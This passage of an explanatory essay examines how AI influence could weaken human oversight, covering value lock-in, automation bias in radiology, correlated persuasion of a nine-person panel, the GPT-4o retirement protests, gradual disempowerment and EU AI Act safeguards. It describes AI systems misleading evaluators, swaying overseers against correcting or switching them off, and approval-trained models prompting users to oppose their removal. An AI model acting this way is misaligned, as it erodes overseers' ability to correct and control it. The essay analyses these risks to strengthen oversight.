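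Parents who want to keep out mainstream culture would also have much better tools. At present, they have to vet every book and find other families who agree with them, and their children may struggle to find work outside the community. An AI could write ten thousand novels that suit the parents' beliefs, teach advanced mathematics without mentioning evolution, and read every message a child receives. If nobody needed a job, isolation would cost the children little money. If medicine also stopped ageing, the elders who made the rules would never hand over control to a younger generation.

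Some of Shlegeris's friends reply that people who thought carefully would not choose this, because they would want their beliefs to depend on evidence. He doubts that most people are like that. He expects that devout believers would switch to another AI if a superintelligent one told them their faith was unfounded. He is not confident in the scenario as a whole, which is a forecast about people's motives without data to support it. But filtering requires much less of an AI than persuasion does, since a filter only has to keep things out.

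The filter would block Colin's assistant, but it would also block Ruth's hens and her cousin. Parents could try to let good arguments through, but they would face Dai's problem of telling them from manipulation, and blocking everything is easier. Ammann's criterion also counts against the parents. A child in such a community has no say in the filter, and the filter would matter most at that age because young people's values are less settled than adults'. Ordinary parents shape their children too, but those children eventually leave home and meet people who disagree.

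### Values kept for a million years

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) considers how long an institution could preserve a set of values, assuming AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Past regimes fell because leaders died, foreigners invaded, supporters rebelled or new technology favoured new ideas. An institution run by AI systems could avoid most of this if people had learned to give those systems reliable goals, because the systems would not age, and those serving as soldiers and police would have no wishes of their own.

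The institution could also store its values as digital minds and keep many copies. If five copies each had an independent 1% chance of an error, a majority of them would be wrong about one time in 100,000. For each new problem, the institution could start a fresh copy that had not had time to drift and ask it what to do. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution which already dominated the world could pursue almost any values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

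They argue only that this would be feasible, and say much less about whether anyone would do it. The values would belong to the institution, so the people living under it might go on changing theirs but would be unable to change how they were governed. It could also happen gradually, with a government first making itself secure for a few decades and then extending the period as it grew surer of its views.

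Forbidding any reasoning that might lead to drift would be an extreme way to prevent it, and would halt progress in philosophy. A person could do the same, and then nothing an AI or anyone else said would ever change what they cared about. The slave owner would have had this perfect resistance if he had kept his oath. *ProgressGym* (2024) gives the abolition of slavery as an example of the moral progress that has kept societies from fixing their values permanently. It proposes that AI systems learn how such changes happen from eight centuries of texts. Historical change is not always progress, so a system trained this way would still need a method for judging which changes to continue.

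Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution may do well to resist all sources of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes and moral reflection. Ruth was open to change in roughly this way, since she would have ignored nagging but listened to her cousin. An AI can still influence people through the sources of change they endorse, because it can supply the facts they reflect on and talk to them before they vote.

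## Would people still correct an AI that had influenced them?

The people who supervise an AI system usually talk to it too. They read its reports, ask it to explain its decisions and may use it to draft their own reports. If it can change other users' priorities, it could also change those of the people who can restrict it or switch it off. In her talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), Anna Gausen of the UK AI Security Institute calls this a weak link in many scenarios where humans lose control of AI, because those scenarios involve the AI getting a person to do something.

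### Four steps from noticing to stopping

Suppose that Amina manages home visits to elderly people for a town council. An AI decides each morning whom the carers will visit, and it has begun to skip people who never complain. Before anything improves, Amina has to get through four steps:

1. She sees that the AI is skipping quiet people.
2. She judges by her own values that this is wrong.
3. She decides to do something about it.
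4. She is able to change the system or stop it.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a similar list. It argues that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they know enough about the situation, have the power to affect it, have self-control and want to do the job properly. Self-control is a separate condition because someone who loses it, for example during a seizure, can't deal with a risk on purpose.

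If Amina keeps her values, that ensures only the second step. She may care about fairness as much as ever but never learn that anyone is going without visits, because the AI's weekly report gives only the average wait. AI systems can also mislead the people who evaluate them. Even if she sees the problem and thinks it unfair, she may put off complaining because the AI has saved the council money and her manager likes it. If she does complain, she may find that only the supplier can change the settings.

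Suppose she has a 90% chance of getting through each step once she reaches it. She then corrects the AI about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If nothing could shake her values, she would always get through the second step, but she would still correct the AI only 73% of the time. Now suppose the weekly report is poor and she has only a 50% chance of seeing the problem. She then corrects the AI 36% of the time, and unshakable values would raise this to 41%. If the report were improved instead, so that she again had a 90% chance of seeing the problem, she would correct the AI 66% of the time.

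Failure at the second step is still worse than one would judge from these numbers, because it is harder to repair. Amina will welcome a better report if she can't see what the AI is doing, but if she has come to believe that people who don't complain don't need visits, she will read that report and see nothing wrong with the AI's actions.

The third step depends partly on what the job is like. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the same four conditions and accepts that designers may not be able to stop someone with bad intentions from overseeing a system badly. It suggests that people are more likely to want to do the work well if they find it motivating and satisfying. Approving an AI's list every morning is unlikely to be motivating or satisfying when the list is nearly always fine.

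### Advice that is usually right

A person who relies too much on automated advice can fail at the first step even if their values haven't changed. They are trusting the AI only about the facts, unlike someone who delegates a moral judgement to it.

Not checking can be reasonable. If the AI makes two bad decisions in every hundred and Amina needs ten minutes to check each one, she will spend more than eight hours for every mistake she finds. After a few months she will probably check less, and she might be right to if the mistakes are minor and scattered. But if they all affect the same people, who rarely complain, she needs to notice the pattern, and she won't by glancing at a few decisions.

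Medicine provides some of the clearest evidence, because doctors and their patients want the same thing and researchers can establish who was right. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues reported an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. All of them presumably wanted to find cancers, and experience protected them only partly. Because the researchers planted the errors, the experiment shows what can happen when an AI is wrong, but not how often AIs are wrong.

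Using an AI for a long time may also weaken the skills people need to catch its mistakes. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues described four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the study didn't capture, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

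The public seems to count on human checking. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans who they would want to read a medical scan if an AI had proved more accurate than a human. 81% preferred an AI and a human together, 14% a human alone and 3% the AI alone. Having a human as a second reader is a sensible precaution, but the mammography experiment suggests that it protects patients much less if the human sees the AI's answer first. Radiologists can give an independent second opinion by writing down their own reading before they look at the AI's.

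### Nine overseers and one assistant

Groups often make important decisions about AI. This seems safer than leaving a decision to one person, because an AI would have to win over most of the group, but how much safer depends on whether it can win them over at the same time.

Suppose that a panel of nine people decides by majority whether the town should keep its AI. Each has a 10% chance of being won over, meaning that the AI brings them to accept something their original values would have led them to reject. If these chances are independent, the AI wins a majority only when five or more separate attempts succeed:

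P(5 or more of 9) = the sum, for k from 5 to 9, of C(9, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0009

Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of nine. The panel gives in about 0.09% of the time, or once in 1,100 decisions. But if all nine prepare for the meeting with the same assistant, and whatever sways one of them sways them all, the panel gives in 10% of the time and is no safer than one person.

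| How the AI wins people over | Chance for each person | Chance that it wins the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10% | 0.09% |
| Half of each person's risk is shared with the others | 10% | 5% |
| All together | 10% | 10% |
| All together, but people are twice as firm | 5% | 5% |
| Independently, but people are much less firm | 30% | 9.9% |

Nine people who each have an independent 30% chance of being won over are about as safe as nine who each have a 10% chance but would all give in or hold out together. For the second panel to be as safe as nine independent people with a 10% chance each, its members would need less than a one in a thousand chance of giving in. No warning or training described so far reduces the chance nearly that much, but the town could easily stop all nine from preparing with the same assistant.

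Even partial dependence greatly increases the risk that the panel fails to stop the AI. In the second row, a shared influence sways the whole panel 5% of the time, and separate influences make up the rest of each person's 10%. The shared influence accounts for nearly all the risk, and a stricter voting rule doesn't remove it. If any one member could stop the AI, the AI would have to win over all nine. That would happen once in a billion decisions if members were swayed independently, but 10% of the time if they were always swayed together.

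Real panels lie somewhere in between. Members who use different assistants are probably more independent, but not fully. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all shifted priorities in the same direction in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, so nine people using three brands of assistant might still be swayed the same way. Members also talk to each other. One may point out what the rest have missed, or one who has accepted the AI's view may pass it on to colleagues who never used it. A panel could reduce the danger by having a few members rely only on the raw records and conversations with carers and residents, and by having everyone write down a verdict before the meeting.

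### When users fought to keep a model

Overseers also have to want to correct an AI, and its users may want it left as it is. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users. When the company launched GPT-5 on 7 August, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. People protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option.

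Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it, mostly for work, and some did both. One user was in "full grief mode". Another ran a creative business with the model's help and lost access to it without notice. Many objected to having no say. Only 31 posts used words such as "forced" or "imposed", but 52% of those made demands about rights or fair treatment, compared with 15% of posts that described losing a choice more mildly or not at all.

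OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that the protest peaked around this second withdrawal. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship with it, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. Only about 2% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about switching to something else.

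*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which would make their attachment a safety problem. This can happen without the model planning it, because people will tend to like a model trained on approval and object when it is withdrawn. In November 2025, between the two withdrawals, an OpenAI employee wrote publicly that GPT-4o was not aligned well enough and he hoped it would die soon. OpenAI continued to offer it for another three months.

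The protests are much weaker evidence that GPT-4o changed anyone's values. People ordinarily value companionship, dependable tools and notice before a business loses a tool it uses, and nobody measured what the protesters cared about before they used the model. There were also few protesters, with Lai's posts coming from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and people who post under a campaign's hashtag are bound to be more committed than other users.

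The protesters also did not oversee GPT-4o. OpenAI kept the power to withdraw the model and was eventually willing to use it. The first protest delayed the removal by about six months, which might matter a great deal with a dangerous system. But OpenAI might have resisted the protest if it had thought GPT-4o was dangerous. A better test would be a model that its maker urgently wanted to withdraw and millions of people wanted to keep.

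Lai recommends that companies prepare for such endings, for example by letting users save an archive, carry parts of the relationship over to another model or keep optional access to the old one. The first two would make a model easier to switch off, but optional access would make it harder if the model itself were the problem.

### A wary public that uses AI anyway

Opposition to AI in the United States has grown as chatbots have spread, whereas it should have faded if using AI made people trust it. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five random-sample surveys, all of which found more negative than positive views of AI. In Pew's survey from June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one. The ratio was about two to one in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In a separate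 Quinnipiac poll in September 2026, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Most Americans also want humans to stay in charge of AI. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten people, including most Democrats and most Republicans, called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the same poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

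In an October poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 62% of respondents saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, as did 67% of those under 50.

Many people use AI despite their concerns about it. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, covered in The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, 67% had used AI in the past month and 65% thought there was too little regulation. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup found a similar pattern across countries, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". People in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future.

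This evidence counts against the idea that years of chatting with AI have made people content to let it take over. It doesn't show that using AI makes people wary of it, because rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways, and Americans have also had several years of news about AI taking jobs. It also doesn't show that people would correct the AI they use themselves. In the October poll, 57% thought AI was bad for society, but 50% thought it was good for them personally. Someone who wants strict rules for AI in general can still protest when a company removes the model they talk to every night.

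Answering a poll also requires no sacrifice, whereas correcting an AI usually means giving something up. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in a September survey that people wanted AI development to slow down. But because they hoped for medical discoveries and thought the country had to compete, very few wanted it to stop completely. People do want control, but that wish competes with others, just as fairness competes with saving money for Amina's council. An AI could avoid correction by making the benefits of leaving it alone seem larger, without turning anyone against human control.

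### Should people hand decisions over?

Some people might give up oversight of AI because they think it is right. On 25 November 2026, the news site Axios reported that some Anthropic employees close to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, believed that humanity will and should safely hand authority to superintelligent AI instead of fighting to keep it. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, critics fear that this handover would gradually erode human free will. Anthropic disputed the report, saying that Amodei had always supported human supervision and that it trains Claude to preserve human control.

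Leaders of rival companies had already spoken out. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, as writing that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Sam Altman of OpenAI said a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" if people had to give up all control over their future to get it.

Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In the reply quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he compared government by AI with autocracy, whose supporters have argued for millennia that it decides better and faster than democracy. Even if that were true, he wrote, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for better and faster decisions, whether an autocrat or an AI makes them. He distinguished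 government by AI from letting AI do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused some unnamed chief executives of repeating that AI should be just a tool without making their products any different.

His critics can point to his earlier remarks. In February he told The New York Times that in cases where lives and safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be leaders and would give orders to humans. Predicting this doesn't mean that he wanted it to happen. The February remark fits his distinction if he meant turning over particular tasks, and there is a good case for doing that. If an AI drives more safely than people do, insisting on a human driver will lead to more deaths.

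The distinction between doing a task and governing is clear for driving a car and running a parliament, but less clear in between. Choosing whom carers visit looks like a task, but it also means deciding whether a lonely man or a frail woman matters more today, which is a small part of governing. A town could hand a hundred such tasks to an AI, each for a good reason, without ever voting on whether an AI should set its priorities. Anyone who wants to keep humans in charge of values therefore has to consider which tasks involve choosing between values, as well as who holds the highest office.

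Nothing in these accounts suggests that an AI talked anyone into wanting a handover. Some thoughtful people may come to want one through their own reasoning and values. The result for oversight would be the same as if an AI had persuaded them, because they would see what the AI was doing and have the power to stop it, but decide not to.

### Could people lose control while keeping their values?

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of control that needs neither a hostile AI nor a sudden leap in what AI can do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

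1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, voters and audiences.
2. AI could take over more and more of what people contribute.
3. Competition favours the companies and countries that make most use of AI, even if few people like the result.
4. Institutions that no longer depend on people have less reason to serve them, and people have less power to make them.

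Therefore, people could lose their influence over society a little at a time, perhaps for good, although no one ever decided that they should.

A government that depends on income tax needs its citizens to be healthy and employed. If it drew most of its money from a few AI companies instead, it would lose little by neglecting them. Culture could change in a similar way. Until now, songs, jokes and moral ideas have spread from person to person, so they had to appeal to people and could not do them too much harm. If AI systems wrote most of them and chose who saw them, ideas might spread because they suited those systems.

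Everyone in Amina's town might still believe that lonely old people deserve visits. But neighbouring towns let their AI cut visits and spend less, and the national government, whose own AI drafts the budget, bases its grants on what the lowest-spending towns spend. Amina sees the problem, thinks it is wrong and wants to act, but the council can't afford to. Fewer old people would get visits each year, even though a questionnaire would show no change in anyone's values.

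These institutions also affect each other and the people in them, so values might not stay the same for long. Children who grow up in a town without visits may never learn to expect them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two accounts of this kind, including Kulveit and colleagues'. It points out that such scenarios assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption is open to doubt, because building AI takes power stations, chip factories, courts and international trade. If the institutions behind these stopped working properly, progress might stall before people had lost much. But institutions could neglect most people and still run power stations well.

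Another objection is that people would notice and use their own AIs to prevent it. A faithful assistant could warn Amina about the grant formula's effects and help her organise other councils against it. This is a strong reply if the assistants serve their users, but even a council that understands the race loses its grant if it restores its visits, unless the others do the same.

The argument is a forecast, and there is little evidence for it so far. Most Americans want their government to keep AI under human control, while President Trump has resisted slowing AI down for fear that China would gain an advantage. Competition between countries is blocking something many voters want, as Kulveit and colleagues would predict. But long before anyone had built an AI, governments disappointed voters and gave foreign rivals as the reason.

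### Safeguards that don't depend on firm individuals

*Artificial Influence* (2023) warned early on that persuasive AI could contribute to a loss of human control. It considered banning persuasive AI, making AI systems identify themselves, building truthful AI and using legal remedies, but concluded that none of these would be airtight. Several newer proposals try to protect oversight even if the AI has already won some people over.

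One safeguard is to decide in advance when to stop using the AI. Before switching the system on, Amina's council could adopt a rule that if more than one resident in twenty goes a week without a visit, the carers return to the old rota until an outside body approves a restart. The council would then act on the values it held before anyone had worked with the AI. But the slave owner's oath never to listen to abolitionists was also made in advance, so such a rule should restrict what the AI may do without forbidding people to reconsider. The rule also works only for harm that someone has thought to measure.

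People can drop a commitment when it becomes hard to keep, so it is more likely to last if somebody else can enforce it. Axios (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had loosened its main safety policy. The previous policy was to pause development of potentially dangerous models, but under the new one the company will not pause if a competitor has released a comparable or better model. Competition was enough to bring about this change without an AI persuading the company. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who thought they could not safely slow down on their own and wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone.

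Outside reviewers could add the independence that the nine-person panel lacked. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* (2026) reports Amodei's proposal that the leading AI companies give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to their systems. That access could let them see problems that no outsider would. But people who spend years inside a company, working with its models every day, may come to see things as its staff do. Rotating the evaluators, and having some work without the company's AI, would help.

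Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, says in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that companies have strong commercial reasons to launch quickly, so any test required before a release is likely to be rushed. She proposes that reviewers assess the most capable models inside each company at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter, whether or not the public can use them yet. Regular reviews could also detect influence that builds slowly, which a test before release can't do because nobody has used the model for long.

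Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this seriously impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban could cover a chatbot that a firm set up to trick people into ruinous investments, but probably not one that dwells on salaries because of its training data, since nobody chose that emphasis to manipulate people and the harm would be hard to prove.

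The Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which would probably include one that decides who receives public care. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on them too much, overrule their decisions and stop them. Those duties would help Amina with the first and fourth steps, but she would still have to want to stop the system. For systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, a safeguard similar to the independent panel but smaller.

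The oversight duties were due to take effect in August 2026. In May, negotiators for the EU's governments and the European Parliament agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices.
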